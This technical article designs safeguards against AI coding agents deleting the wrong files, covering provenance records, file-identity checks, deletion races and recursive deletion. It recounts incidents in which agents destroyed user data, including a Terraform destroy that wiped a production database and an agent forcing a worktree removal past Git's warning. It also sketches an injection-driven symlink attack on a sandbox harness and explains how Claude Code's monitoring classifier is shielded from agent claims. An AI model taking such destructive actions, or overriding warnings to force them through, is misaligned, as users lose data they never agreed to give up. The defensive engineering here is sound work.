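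When the harness shortens the history of a long session, the list of created files can disappear from the conversation, and the agent might then guess which files it created. The record is kept outside the conversation, so the agent can still request the list when it needs it. The harness also checks each deletion against the record, even if the agent misremembers.

### Six files at the end of a session

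Suppose Ana asks an agent to check the links on her website and clean up afterwards. The session starts at 10:00, and the harness records the files that its own file tools and shell commands create. At 10:40 the agent proposes to delete six files.

| File | What happened | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_links.py` | The agent created it at 10:04 | The entry matches and the hash is unchanged | Delete |
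| `results.csv` | The script overwrote Ana's file from March | The name was already in use | Keep, and tell Ana that the old contents are gone |
| `notes.md` | The agent created it at 10:10, and Ana added two paragraphs at 10:25 | The hash has changed | Ask |
| `index_old.html` | The agent renamed Ana's `index.html` at 10:12 | The birth time is in 2024 | Keep, or restore the old name |
| `dist/bundle.js` | A build created it at 10:15, along with the folder | The entry matches and the hash is unchanged | Delete |
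| `config.bak` | The agent copied `config.json` at 10:18 and then edited the original | The entry matches, but the source has changed | Ask |

The agent may delete two of the six without asking. If it had relied on a simple list of every path it had written or renamed, it could have deleted all six without asking, and Ana would have lost her old home page, her two paragraphs and her earlier settings.

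`config.bak` shows the limits of the rule. The agent created it, and nobody has changed it since. The harness prompts for confirmation only because the recorded command lists `config.json` as the source, and that file no longer matches the copy. If a script had made the copy, the command field might have contained only `python prepare.py`, and the harness would then have allowed the deletion.

### A state file that listed too much

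In March 2026 the press reported a clean-up that went wrong because the list of what to delete had too many entries. It involved Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure such as servers and databases from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The state file therefore resembles a provenance record, but for cloud resources instead of files on a disk.

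In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code on 26 February to add a new website to the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his platform for data courses. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he wanted to save a few dollars a month. He had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing resources and began building everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls a plan to create a hundred resources when he had expected five or six. He stopped the process partway and told the agent to show him a list of the new resources, then delete only those.

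While the agent removed the duplicates, Grigorev brought over an archive of his old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with an old one that listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev hadn't noticed the replacement and let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

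Terraform had created everything on the list, so the agent's argument resembled the creation-only rule, but the course platform dated from long before this session. A session field would have separated the old resources from the new ones. Exclusive creation would have prevented the replacement, because a state file already existed at that path. The file was also in the working folder, where the agent could change it. The empty list had led only to duplicates and some cleanup, but acting on the overlong list destroyed two and a half years of course data.

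The press accounts are less precise about the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* says Grigorev uploaded the state file himself, but in both of his own accounts he supplied the archive and the agent unpacked it. Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but leaves out the state file replacement that made `terraform destroy` so damaging.

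### Claude Code's rule on pre-session files

Claude Code applies a version of the creation-only rule in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews commands in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes lists "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session" among the actions the classifier blocks by default. The classifier also blocks Claude from deleting stateful resources, such as databases, that it didn't create in the session, unless the user named them. It allows Claude to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. In shared temporary folders, it blocks deletion by wildcard or age, so Claude has to name a specific path.

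The classifier bases its verdict on the transcript, and the documentation describes no log of created files. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions, and Claude's tool calls other than read-only lookups, but not the results of those calls. If Claude wrote `check_links.py` with a file tool, the classifier can find the call, but if a script created forty files, their names may appear nowhere in the transcript. The classifier also wouldn't see a directory listing that showed a file was already there.

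Before a command such as `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. But an untracked file is just one that Git isn't following, so this doesn't distinguish Ana's new draft from the agent's scratch file.

Anthropic acknowledges "a tradeoff in terms of provenance" in its post on the design. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the user never named a particular job, it can't determine whether Claude found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. Withholding tool results also keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the classifier through them. Anthropic removes Claude's own prose too, so that a claim that a target is "definitely agent-owned" can't influence the classifier's decision. A provenance record would fit well with this design because it doesn't rely on the agent's claims either,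 and it could supply the missing history without passing on any file contents.

According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the rules are prose that the classifier interprets, and a user's request can override any built-in block except the one on sending data out. The user has to describe the exact action, so "clean up the repo" is not enough. Allow rules also override these blocks, and the default ones include "Local file operations in your working directory". The published summary doesn't make clear whether the allow rule or the block applies to a file in the project that existed before the session. Edits through Claude's file tools in that directory mostly skip the classifier, so Claude can overwrite an old file there without any review.

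## Checking that a file is still the one the agent made

The provenance record shows which files the agent created, but `unlink` takes a path and removes whatever file has that name at the time. The harness therefore needs to check the file's identity just before deleting it, by comparing the details of the file now at the path with the recorded entry. If they differ, the harness treats the file as a pre-session file and asks the user.

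A matching path is weak evidence that a file is still the one the agent made. After the agent wrote `check_links.py` at 10:04, Ana or her editor may have put a different file at that path. Git can also replace files when she switches branches, and a second agent working in the same folder may have picked the same name, because agents tend to choose obvious names such as `test.py`.

### Device and inode number

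In the record, `check_links.py` has inode 914207 on device 259:2. If Ana's editor renames a new file over it, the path leads to a different inode and the comparison correctly fails.

Security software has long identified files by their device and inode numbers. CA Technologies' *How File Protection Works* (2013) describes a Unix product that looks up both numbers for each protected file at startup. Because it recognises a file by these numbers, it also protects the file's other hard links. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, the product waits until the file is created and then records its numbers.

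In a mailing-list exchange about filter rules of this kind, Grubb (2005) pointed out that a file can get a new inode number when a program deletes and recreates it, as happens with rotated logs and `/etc/shadow`, which holds a Unix system's password data. Chavez (2005) replied, "Then use both?" If a rule protects a file by its inode number, the recreated file has no protection. In a deletion check, a changed number only means that the harness has to ask the user, so the harness can safely require both the path and the numbers to match.

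### Birth time

An inode number identifies a file only while the file exists. After that, the file system may give the number to another file. *xfs inodes not neessarily unique* (Little Code, 2020) gives an example from XFS, a common Linux file system. A user created a temporary file with inode 135, deleted it and created another, which also had inode 135.

The same can happen on ext4, the default on many Linux systems. Its allocation code, Card, Tweedie and Miller's *linux/fs/ext4/ialloc.c*, normally starts in the region of the disk that holds the parent directory and takes the first free inode number there. A file that Ana saves right after a deletion in the same folder can easily get the old number. The code avoids recently freed numbers only when ext4 runs without its journal, a log that protects the disk's records in a crash. It then waits 60 seconds before reusing a number, or 360 if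 the disk hasn't yet received the updated inode, but reuses one sooner if it finds no other. Ts'o (2020), in *ext4*, raised the basic wait from 5 seconds because reuse was causing inconsistent metadata, and the wait was never meant to help programs recognise files.

According to a reply in a forum thread started by SadhanaP (2021), OneFS, a file system for storage clusters, never reuses numbers.

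Birth time distinguishes the old file from the new one. If the agent's script was created at 10:04:12.481 and the file now at inode 914207 was created at 10:21:05.330, they are different files.

On Linux, a program reads a file's birth time with the `statx` call. According to *statx(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the `stx_mask` field shows which values the file system filled in, so the harness has to check it. If the file system doesn't store birth times, the birth time field may hold a dummy value such as zero, both in the record and at the time of the check. A comparison that ignores the mask would count these as a match.

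Two files can also share a birth time. Linux often takes timestamps from a clock that advances only every few milliseconds. If a build tool or other script deletes a file and creates another within that interval, which is too short for a person to do it by hand, the new file may have the same inode number and birth time as the old one.

### Generation number

Some file systems store a generation number in each inode and change it when the inode number is reused for a new file. *Index Nodes* in the Linux kernel documentation labels the ext4 field "File version (for NFS)". NFS is a system for sharing files over a network. An NFS client keeps an identifier for each file it uses, and without the generation number, an old identifier could lead to a newer, unrelated file.

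Card and colleagues' code gives every new inode a random 32-bit generation number. A new file that reuses an inode number has a 1 in 2³² chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of also having the old generation number. This makes the generation number better evidence than a coarse timestamp that the file is the same one, provided the file system sets the number properly. According to *Inode generation number handling*, a 1999 post on the Linux kernel mailing list, ext2 once cleared the number and then added one for each new file, so the number didn't reveal reuse.

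Programs can't always read the generation number, because some file systems don't support `FS_IOC_GETVERSION`, the Linux request for it. Down ran into this when he wrote a kernel patch for a different problem, in which a 32-bit counter of inode numbers could wrap around and give two existing files the same number. He considered it fair for applications to expect the device and inode number together to identify one file. The harness should record the generation number where it is available, but the check has to work without it.

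### Contents

When Ana edits the agent's script in place, only the contents and a few related fields change, so the device, inode number, birth time and generation number stay the same.

Comparing file sizes is quick and catches most edits, but it misses edits that leave the size the same, such as changing a timeout from 5 to 9 seconds. Comparing modification times usually catches these. However, programs can set the modification time to any value, so an edited file can appear unchanged, and the `touch` command updates it without changing the contents, so an unedited file can appear changed. Comparing content hashes is the most reliable check, but it requires reading the whole file, which takes eight seconds for a 4-gigabyte file at 500 megabytes per second.

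The harness can avoid most of this work by using the change time, another timestamp in the inode. According to *inode(7)* in the Linux manual pages, the system updates it after writes and after changes to the owner, permissions or link count. Unlike the modification time, programs can't set it to a chosen value through the usual calls. If the change time still matches the record, the harness can normally skip the hash. If it differs, the harness compares sizes first and computes the hash only if the sizes match. The timestamps may lag behind writes from programs that edit a file as if it were memory, so the harness should compute the hash anyway for a file that would be hard to replace.

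A hash can't replace the other fields. All empty files have the same hash, and projects contain many of them, such as the `__init__.py` files that mark Python packages. If Ana deletes the agent's empty file and creates her own with the same name, the hash still matches. The harness needs the birth time or inode number to tell the two files apart.

### Link count

The link count helps predict what a deletion would destroy. If `check_links.py` had one name when the agent created it and now has two, someone has made a hard link to it. Removing the recorded name would leave the contents available under the other one, so refusing to delete it would protect little data. The extra link shows that somebody wanted to keep the file, though, and the harness could mention the link to Ana as a precaution.

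A fall in the count is more serious. Suppose the agent made a hard link to one of Ana's files, raising the count to 2, and Ana then removed the original name. The count is now 1, and deleting the agent's link would destroy the only copy of her data. Even when the count is 2, the harness can't determine from the inode where the other name is or whether Ana knows about it, because the inode doesn't list its names.

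### File type, without following links

The older Unix calls `stat` and `lstat` both read an inode's details. If the path ends in a symlink, `stat` follows it and returns the target's details, while `lstat` returns the symlink's own. The newer `statx` follows symlinks unless the flag `AT_SYMLINK_NOFOLLOW` is set.

Suppose Ana likes the agent's script, so she moves it to `/home/ana/tools` and leaves a symlink at the old path to keep her website's build working. Moving a file within one file system preserves its inode, and `stat` follows symlinks, so a check that uses `stat` on the old path still finds the right inode number, birth time, size and hash, even though that path is now Ana's symlink. A plain `unlink` would remove only the symlink and break the build. A harness that first resolved the path to its final target, as many programs do, would delete the script from her tools folder.

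With `lstat`, the harness sees a symlink where it recorded an ordinary file, and it stops. This protects only the last component of the path, since both calls follow symlinks in the directories that lead to it. (Links inside a directory tree need their own precautions.)

### Six cases for one file

The table shows what the harness might find when it checks `check_links.py` at 10:40. Every row has the same path and device.

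| What happened | Type | Inode | Birth time | Size in bytes | Hash | Fields that differ from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File | 914207 | 10:04:12.481 | 2,310 | `7c1e…` | None |
| Ana deleted it, and her new file reused the inode number | File | 914207 | 10:21:05.330 | 5,904 | `b20f…` | Birth time, size, hash |
| Her editor renamed a changed version over it | File | 914391 | 10:25:40.017 | 2,402 | `e955…` | Inode, birth time, size, hash |
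| She changed one digit in place | File | 914207 | 10:04:12.481 | 2,310 | `41aa…` | Hash |
| She moved it and left a symlink | Symlink | 914502 | 10:31:22.604 | 30 | Not computed | Type, inode, birth time, size |
| Her editor saved it again without changes | File | 914420 | 10:28:09.752 | 2,310 | `7c1e…` | Inode, birth time |

In the second row, the harness would have deleted Ana's new script if it had checked only the device and inode number. Changing one digit changes no field in the table except the hash. The symlink's size is 30 because Linux counts the characters in the path it contains, `/home/ana/tools/check_links.py`.

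In the last row, the check refuses the deletion needlessly. Ana opened the script, changed nothing and pressed save, and her editor wrote a new file with the same contents. A harness could allow the deletion because the hash matches, but a matching hash doesn't prove that the file is the same one, as the empty files show, so asking is the better default. A check that required the modification time to match would also refuse after a harmless `touch`, so the harness should use that time only to decide whether to compute the hash.

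### Missing and misleading fields

| System | Birth time | File identifier | How a program can detect reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | `statx`, if the file system stores it | Device and inode number | Generation number, on some file systems |
| macOS | `stat` | Device and inode number | Birth time, or a generation number that only administrators can read |
| Windows, on NTFS | File information for an open handle | Volume serial number and file ID | The file ID includes a sequence number |

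The Linux documentation is partly out of date on birth time. Debian's copy of *inode(7)* still lists it as unsupported by most Linux file systems, though someone left a comment in the page's source asking whether ext4 and XFS support it. Ext4 does, because Card and colleagues' code sets a creation time on every new inode. A harness should check `stx_mask` rather than rely on a list of file systems that support birth time.

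On macOS, setting a file's modification time to a date before its birth time moves the birth time back too, so a file unpacked from an old archive can appear to have been created years ago. The harness avoids a false mismatch by recording the birth time after unpacking finishes.

NTFS, the usual Windows file system, changes the sequence number in the file ID when it reuses a deleted file's entry, so the new file has a different ID. Birth times are less reliable. If a program removes a file and another file takes the same name within about 15 seconds, Windows by default gives the new file the old one's birth time. Microsoft added this for programs that save by replacing a file, but the check has to catch those replacements too. On Windows, the harness should therefore compare file IDs rather than rely on birth times.

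Linux containers, which run programs in isolation, often use an overlay file system. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* explains how this file system shows two directory trees as one. The lower tree, typically the container's image, stays unchanged, and the upper tree receives all writes. When a program first writes to a file from the lower tree, the system copies the file to the upper tree and changes the copy.

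In some configurations, a file's inode number and device can change while the overlay is in use. According to Brown's documentation, the numbers are stable when all layers are on one underlying file system, or when the `xino` option is on and the numbers don't overflow. Files that the agent creates start out in the upper tree and don't need to be copied there, so the problem mainly affects files that came with the image.

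Copying a file up can also change its birth time without changing its inode number. The overlay source code hosted by android-kvm reads a file's attributes from the copy in use but keeps the original's inode number. If the image contains a `config.json` from 2024 and the agent edits it at 10:15, the file may then show a birth time of 10:15. At worst, this makes the identity check refuse a deletion needlessly. But a harness that treated any birth time after 10:00 as proof that the agent had created the file would delete the old configuration.

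Network file systems may return cached metadata instead of fetching it from the server. A deletion check should call `statx` with the `AT_STATX_FORCE_SYNC` flag, which makes the client fetch current values. NFS version 3 has no field for birth time, and some clients for Windows shares can generate their own inode numbers. FAT has no inodes, so Linux generates numbers for files on FAT-formatted USB sticks, and these may change when the user plugs the stick in again. If the harness can't get a stable identifier, it should treat the file as unidentified and ask the user.

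### The check-to-delete gap

Suppose the harness checks `check_links.py` at 10:40:00.000 and every field matches. Twenty milliseconds later, Ana's editor renames a new version onto the path. Ten milliseconds after that, the harness calls `unlink` and deletes the version she just saved, even though the check was correct when it ran.

The risk depends largely on the length of the gap. Suppose Ana's editor saves this way every 60 seconds and the harness deletes at a random moment. A save will fall within a 50-microsecond gap between two system calls in about one of every 1.2 million deletions, and within a 30-second gap in half of them. Gaps that long occur when a model runs `stat` in one tool call and `rm` in a later one, or when the harness checks the file and then waits for the user's approval. The harness should check the file after the approval and delete it itself, without starting a shell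 in between.

Security researchers have studied this kind of gap for decades. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed programs that check a file by name and then use the name again, which gives an attacker time to change what the name refers to. They focused on privileged programs that work on files an ordinary user can replace. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proposed repeating the check many times, so that an attacker would have to make a well-timed swap for each one. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a paper with the same main title, defeated this defence by using long chains of directories to slow down each lookup, which gave the attacker time to make every swap.

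For an agent on a personal computer, the usual risk is that Ana, her programs or other agents change the file between the check and the deletion in the course of ordinary work. None of them is trying to exploit that gap, so making it very short removes most of the risk. None of the incidents described earlier is known to have involved this gap, and the danger of wrong paths is far better documented.

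An attacker whose code runs under Ana's account gains little from the race, because that code can delete her files directly. The race matters more if the harness has greater access than the agent's commands. Suppose a sandbox lets those commands write only to the project, while the harness runs outside the sandbox and deletes recorded files on request. Hostile text on a web page could lead the agent to start a background script that waits for the check and then replaces the folder `build` with a symlink to Ana's Documents. The harness would then follow the link and delete a file in Documents that the script could not have deleted itself.

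### Why Linux can't join the check to the removal

Linux has no system call that deletes a file through an open handle, which would be the simplest way to delete exactly the file that was checked. `unlink` accepts a path, and *UNLINKAT(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes a variant that accepts an open directory and a name. Neither lets the caller specify which inode it expects.

Douglas (2015), in *Add AT_EMPTY_PATH ability to unlinkat() and renameat() for direct use of fds*, reported this as a shortcoming of the kernel. The best procedure he could find had four steps:

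1. Ask the kernel for the current path of the open file.
2. Open the directory that contains it.
3. Check that the name in that directory still has the same device and inode number.
4. Remove the name.

Another program can still swap the file between steps 3 and 4. Douglas proposed letting `unlinkat` take only the open file. Ian Pilcher objected that a file can have several names. If a program opens a file, someone adds two hard links, and the original name then disappears, the kernel can't determine which remaining name to remove. Douglas answered that Linux keeps track of the name used to open the file and follows it through renames. Pali Rohár showed that this fails when a program renames a file by adding a new link and removing the old one, because Linux then reports the file as deleted.

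Pilcher suggested instead a call that takes both the open file and the name, and removes the name only if it still leads to that file. This avoids the objection about hard links, because the caller chooses the name. Rohár raised the idea with the kernel developers on linux-fsdevel in December 2017, in *Race-free unlinking of directory entries*. The bug report was still open in July 2024.

The thread focused more on ordinary programs than on attackers. Thiago Macieira described a case in which another process replaces the file with a new copy and the deletion then removes that copy. Rohár asked readers to imagine correctly written applications designed not to destroy data.

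### Shortening or closing the gap

On any Unix system, the harness can open the parent directory once and perform both the check and the removal relative to that handle. If someone then renames `/home/ana/site` and puts another folder in its place, both steps still apply to the original directory. This also protects against the sandboxed script in the example above. If the script replaces `build` before the harness opens the folder, the file inside won't match the record, and if it does so afterwards, the harness is already working in the real folder. Someone could still replace the file itself, but only in the short time between the system calls for the check and the removal.

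FreeBSD has the call that Pilcher and Rohár wanted. According to FreeBSD's *unlink(2)* manual page, `funlinkat` was added in version 13.0 and takes a directory, a name and an open file. If the name no longer refers to that file, the call returns the error `EDEADLK` and removes nothing. The harness can open `check_links.py` without following links, compare the fields and hash through the handle, and then call `funlinkat`. This doesn't protect against editing in place. If Ana changes the file's contents after the harness has computed the hash, `funlinkat` still deletes it because it is the same file.

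On Windows, a program can delete a file through an open handle. Douglas describes how the program marks the file for deletion without using its current path, and the name disappears some time after the last handle closes. The program can also open the file in a mode that prevents others from writing to it, renaming it or deleting it while the handle is open. The harness can then check the file and delete it without anyone replacing or editing it in between. It has to open the path without following links, because otherwise, if the path is a link, the handle will refer to the link's target. If Ana already has the file open for writing, the harness's attempt to open it will fail, and her having it open is a good reason not to delete it.

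On Linux and macOS, the harness can get close to this by renaming the file before the final check:

1. Create a private directory on the same file system, open only to the user's account.
2. Run the identity check once at the original path, so that an obviously different file stays where it is.
3. Rename the file into the private directory under a new, random name.
4. Run the full check again there, including the hash.
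5. If everything matches, delete the file. Otherwise, move it back to its original path.

The rename moves whichever file has the name at that moment, so a last-second replacement also ends up in the private directory, where the second check detects it. No ordinary program will then replace the file, because it would still be using the old name. When moving a file back, the harness should use a rename that fails if the original name is taken, such as one with Linux's `RENAME_NOREPLACE` flag, so that it doesn't overwrite a file Ana saved during the check. If the name is taken, the harness leaves the moved file where it is and tells her.

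The private directory must be on the same file system as the file, because a plain rename can't move a file between file systems. Copying the file instead would create a new inode and defeat the check. A rename also commonly updates the change time, so the harness can't use that field to skip the hash in step 4.

A program that already has the file open can keep writing to it after the move, and edits made between the hash and the deletion are lost. The file is also missing from its usual place during the check, so a program that looks for it then may report an error or create an empty replacement before the harness can restore a file that fails the check. This interval is longer for large files because they take longer to hash.

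If the harness crashes after the rename, the file stays in the private directory under a name that nobody will recognise. To avoid losing it, the harness can record the file's original path before the move and look for leftover files at its next launch. It could also quarantine checked files in the private directory for a few days instead of deleting them at once.

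## Deleting a directory tree

Recursive deletion removes a directory and everything in it, so an agent needs to check the directory's contents as well as its identity. Suppose the agent creates a folder named `build` at 10:15 and Ana saves her notes in it at 10:25. The record correctly lists `build` as the agent's, and its inode and birth time still match, but `rm -r build` would delete Ana's notes.

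A wrong path also does more damage in a recursive deletion, because the command removes everything under its root, the directory where it starts, while `unlink` removes only one file. cc-safe-setup, a safety project for Claude Code users, lists an incident in which one `rm -rf`, run during a project "clean up", removed 3,467 files, about 7 GB.

### Folders that one program makes and others fill

The creator of a folder often doesn't own its contents, as Git worktrees show. A worktree is an extra working folder for an existing repository. *git-worktree(1)*, in Git's manual, suggests worktrees for experiments that shouldn't disturb other work, and coding tools create them so that several agents can work in parallel. The tool creates the folder, then agents and the user add files to it.

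In the Cursor forum thread *Worktree lost when model switches*, a user lost uncommitted work from a worktree and had to have agents redo it. A reply pointed to a clean-up that runs every six hours by default and deletes the oldest worktrees that Cursor manages. In another thread, *Archiving an agent deletes its worktree immediately*, a user asked Cursor never to delete a worktree open as the active workspace, and to require confirmation before deleting one with uncommitted changes. The reply agreed the deletion shouldn't happen.

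Inklings Codex's *worktree ownership boundary* describes an agent that assumed its session had created every worktree in a shared folder. One belonged to the user and held unfinished work from an earlier session. When Git warned about modified or untracked files, the agent repeated the removal command with `--force`. The user could recover the branch but not the uncommitted changes. A session field in the provenance record would have prevented this loss, but not the losses in Cursor, where the tool had created the folders. Preventing those losses requires checking each file inside the folders.

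### The algorithm

The harness can delete a tree by walking through it and applying the creation-only rule to every entry.

```
delete_tree(path):
    if path is empty: refuse
    root = absolute path, with links resolved in every part but the last
    if root is a protected directory or contains one: refuse
    parent = open the directory that holds root
    top = open_dir(parent, name of root)
    if top failed to open or does not match the record: refuse
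    clear(top)
    rmdir(parent, name of root)

clear(dir):
    for each name in dir:
        info = details of name, without following links
        if info does not match the record: keep it
        else if info describes a directory:
            sub = open_dir(dir, name)
            if sub failed to open: keep it
            else if sub and info differ in device or inode: keep it
            else:
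                clear(sub)
                rmdir(dir, name)
        else:
            unlink(dir, name)

open_dir(dir, name):
    open the directory called name inside dir
    fail if it is a link or lies on another mount
```

The test for an empty path has to come before the path is resolved, because many path libraries turn an empty string into the working directory. Resolving a variable that has no value can therefore make the whole project the root of the deletion. According to Anthropic's release notes for *claude-code v2.1.205*, auto mode now takes a related precaution and asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable that it can't resolve from context.

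The protected directories should include the top of the file system, the system directories, the user's home directory, the project folder and the top of each drive. The harness also has to refuse to delete any directory that contains one of them. For example, deleting `/home` would also delete `/home/ana`. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the poster blamed both the quoting error and the lack of any check for a drive root, home directory or workspace root.

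Comparing the text of paths isn't enough to recognize a protected directory, because a directory can have more than one path. On macOS, `/etc` is a symlink to `/private/etc`, so a list containing only `/etc` misses `/private/etc`. Anthropic later added `/private/etc` and several similar paths to the removal targets that Claude Code treats as dangerous. A harness can avoid listing every path by comparing the device and inode numbers of the tree's opened root with those of the protected directories.

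The walk opens each directory relative to its parent's handle and compares it with the details it just read. If someone replaces `cache` between the read and the open, the open fails if the replacement is a link, and the inode differs if it is another directory. `rmdir`, the call that removes a directory, still takes a name, so a late swap could make it remove the wrong one. Ana could lose only an empty directory this way, because `rmdir` fails if anything is left inside.

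For ordinary files, `unlink` leaves the check-to-delete gap described earlier, and the same remedies apply.

### Ana's notes, a link and a mount point

Suppose the agent built Ana's website in `build`, which now looks like this:

```
build/
    app.js
    notes.txt
    photos -> /home/ana/photos
    cache/
        page1.html
    data/
```

The agent created everything except `notes.txt`. It made `photos` a symlink so the site could show her pictures. It created `data` as an empty folder, and her development software then mounted `/home/ana/datasets` there. Mounting makes a file system or directory accessible at a chosen folder, so her datasets now appear in `build/data`.

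| Entry | What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `app.js` | A match with the record | Deletes it |
| `notes.txt` | No entry in the record | Keeps it |
| `photos` | A recorded symlink | Deletes the link and leaves the pictures alone |
| `cache/page1.html` | A match with the record | Deletes it |
| `cache` | A recorded directory, now empty | Removes it with `rmdir` |
| `data` | The inode of the mounted directory, which differs from the record | Keeps it, with everything inside |
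| `build` | A recorded directory that still holds two entries | Tries `rmdir`, which fails |

The harness then reports to Ana that `notes.txt` and the mount are still there. If she moves her notes and unmounts the datasets, a second run can remove the remaining folders.

By contrast, `rm -rf build` would delete `notes.txt` and all the datasets. It would not delete her pictures, but a carelessly written script that followed the symlink would delete those too.

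The algorithm may leave behind some files that the agent created. If Ana creates a subfolder and the agent writes a log file into it, the harness keeps the whole subfolder because the agent didn't create that subfolder. A more thorough version could enter the subfolder and delete just the log.

### Mounts with the same device number

A tool can usually detect a mount by comparing device numbers, since separate file systems have different ones. This method can miss a bind mount, which makes an existing directory appear at a second location. In the example, `build/data` and `/home/ana/datasets` show the same directory with the same device number. If `build` is on that file system too, its device number matches that of `build/data`, and the tool doesn't detect the mount.

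The record happened to reveal the mount because the inode had changed. It might not have helped if the agent had also created the datasets, or if Ana had approved deleting a tree of older files. The harness therefore also needs to check for mounts directly.

Linux provides such a check in `openat2`, a call for opening files that was new in Linux 5.6. The caller can restrict how the kernel follows the path, and *openat2(2)* in the Linux manual pages documents these options:

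| Option | When opening fails | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Any part of the path is a symlink | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The path crosses a mount point, including a bind mount | `EXDEV` |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The path leads outside the starting directory | `EXDEV` |

The older `O_NOFOLLOW` flag checks only the last part of a path. If the harness opened `build/cache/page1.html` with it and someone had replaced `cache` with a symlink, the kernel would follow the link. The algorithm's walk opens one name at a time, so `O_NOFOLLOW` is enough to stop it at symlinks. Stopping it at a bind mount requires `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`.

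`openat2` only opens files, so the harness uses it to reach a directory safely and then removes entries through the resulting handle. It is slightly awkward to use because the GNU C library has no wrapper for it. The manual advises making the restrictions on symlinks and mounts configurable, since both are common and a program may otherwise fail on a valid path. During deletion, such a failure only means asking the user an extra question. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call can also fail with `EAGAIN` if the kernel can't rule out that a `..` led outside the starting directory during a concurrent change. The harness can then retry, but it shouldn't fall back to an unrestricted open.

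### What the standard tools do

GNU `rm`, the usual version on Linux, refuses by default to delete `/` recursively. This doesn't stop `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces `/*` with the top-level directories, none of which is `/` itself. The home directory has no special protection either.

GNU's *rm* describes two options for handling mounts. With `--one-file-system`, `rm` skips any directory on a different file system from the directory named in the command. With `--preserve-root=all`, it rejects any directory named in the command that is on a different file system from its parent. In the manual's example, someone bind-mounts `/home` into a disposable system tree and forgets about it, so deleting the tree also deletes everyone's files. `--one-file-system` prevents this only if `/home` is on a different file system from the tree.

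The test in Debian's *one-file-system.sh* bind-mounts a directory from another partition at `a/b`, deletes `a` with `--one-file-system`, and expects `rm` to skip `a/b` with a message about a different device. The same limit applies here, because `rm` would not skip a bind mount from the same partition. Even so, the option would probably have protected the Windows drives in the Mythic Society case, since WSL2 mounts them as separate file systems.

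`--preserve-root=all` can miss a directory mounted between its check and the deletion, as Chazelas (2020) showed in *race condition in rm --preserve-root=all*. He paused `rm` in a debugger just after it had compared a directory with its parent, mounted another directory over it and let `rm` continue. `rm` then deleted inside the mounted directory, even though `--one-file-system` was also on. Chazelas suggested opening the directory before comparing it, as the algorithm does.

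With `-I`, `rm` prompts once before it starts if the command is recursive or names more than three files. An `-f` later in the command cancels this, so a user who has aliased `rm` to `rm -I` gets no prompt when an agent runs `rm -rf`.

Python's `shutil.rmtree` deletes a directory tree, but it won't delete one if the root is a symlink. According to Python's *shutil*, `rmtree` uses an implementation that resists symlink attacks wherever the operating system has the necessary calls. A program can check `rmtree.avoids_symlink_attacks` to see whether that implementation is in use. This attribute doesn't cover mounts, and `rmtree` has no option to stay on one file system.

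The documentation also includes an example error handler for Windows that clears a file's read-only attribute and retries the deletion. This is convenient for a developer's own files, but a user may have set the attribute deliberately, and an agent that copies the example will remove that protection without asking.

Rust's `remove_dir_all` was supposed to remove symlinks without following them, but it checked whether an entry was a symlink and then deleted the directory in a separate step. An attacker could swap the directory for a symlink between the two steps. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2022-21658)* (2022) gives the example of an attacker without permission to delete `sensitive/`, who waits for a privileged program to start deleting `temp/foo` and then replaces `foo` with a symlink to `sensitive/`. The group's own attack reliably succeeded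 within a couple of seconds.

The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.58.0. The developers mitigated it in 1.58.1, except on a few systems without suitable calls, such as macOS before 10.10. Florian Weimer had reported the same problem in 2018, but the group hadn't recognised how serious it was. The advisory also warns that checks made before calling `remove_dir_all` don't help, because someone can still change the tree afterwards. A harness that inspects a tree and then passes its path to `rm -rf` has the same weakness.

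| Tool | If the root is a symlink | Symlinks inside | Mounts inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU `rm -r` | Removes the link | Removes the links | Enters them, unless `--one-file-system` detects a different device |
| Python `shutil.rmtree` | Refuses | Removes the links | Enters them |
| Rust `remove_dir_all` | Removes the link | Removes the links | Enters them |

None of the three checks who created a file, so each would delete Ana's notes.

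### Clean-ups that followed a link out of the tree

Most of the documented escapes involve Windows junctions, the type of link that caused the reported loss of 48,218 live files. Creating a symlink on Windows requires a special privilege by default, but ordinary users can create junctions. The Git for Windows project describes junctions as a popular alternative to symlinks for this reason.

Git itself followed junctions for years. The command `git clean -dfx` removes files that Git isn't tracking, such as build output. In *Can git-clean remove junction points instead of recursively removing the contained files?*, Bond (2012) reported that the command entered a junction in a folder of temporary build files and deleted configuration files his team had checked in.

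Five years later, Birkelund (2017) reported the same kind of loss in *git clean -fdx deletes tracked files*. His repository had two packages, one of which depended on the other. After he ran `npm install`, which sets up a JavaScript project's dependencies, `git clean` deleted the files of the package the other depended on. Kevin Daudt couldn't reproduce this on Linux, where the command removed only untracked files, and Andrew Ardill suspected that junctions were the cause. The lost files were tracked, so Git could restore their last committed versions but not later edits.

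*clean* (Schindelin, 2018) made Git check whether a directory is a mount point or junction before entering it. A companion change lets Git remove the junction without touching its target. Schindelin made an exception for targets inside the same worktree, which the clean-up might reach by their ordinary path anyway.

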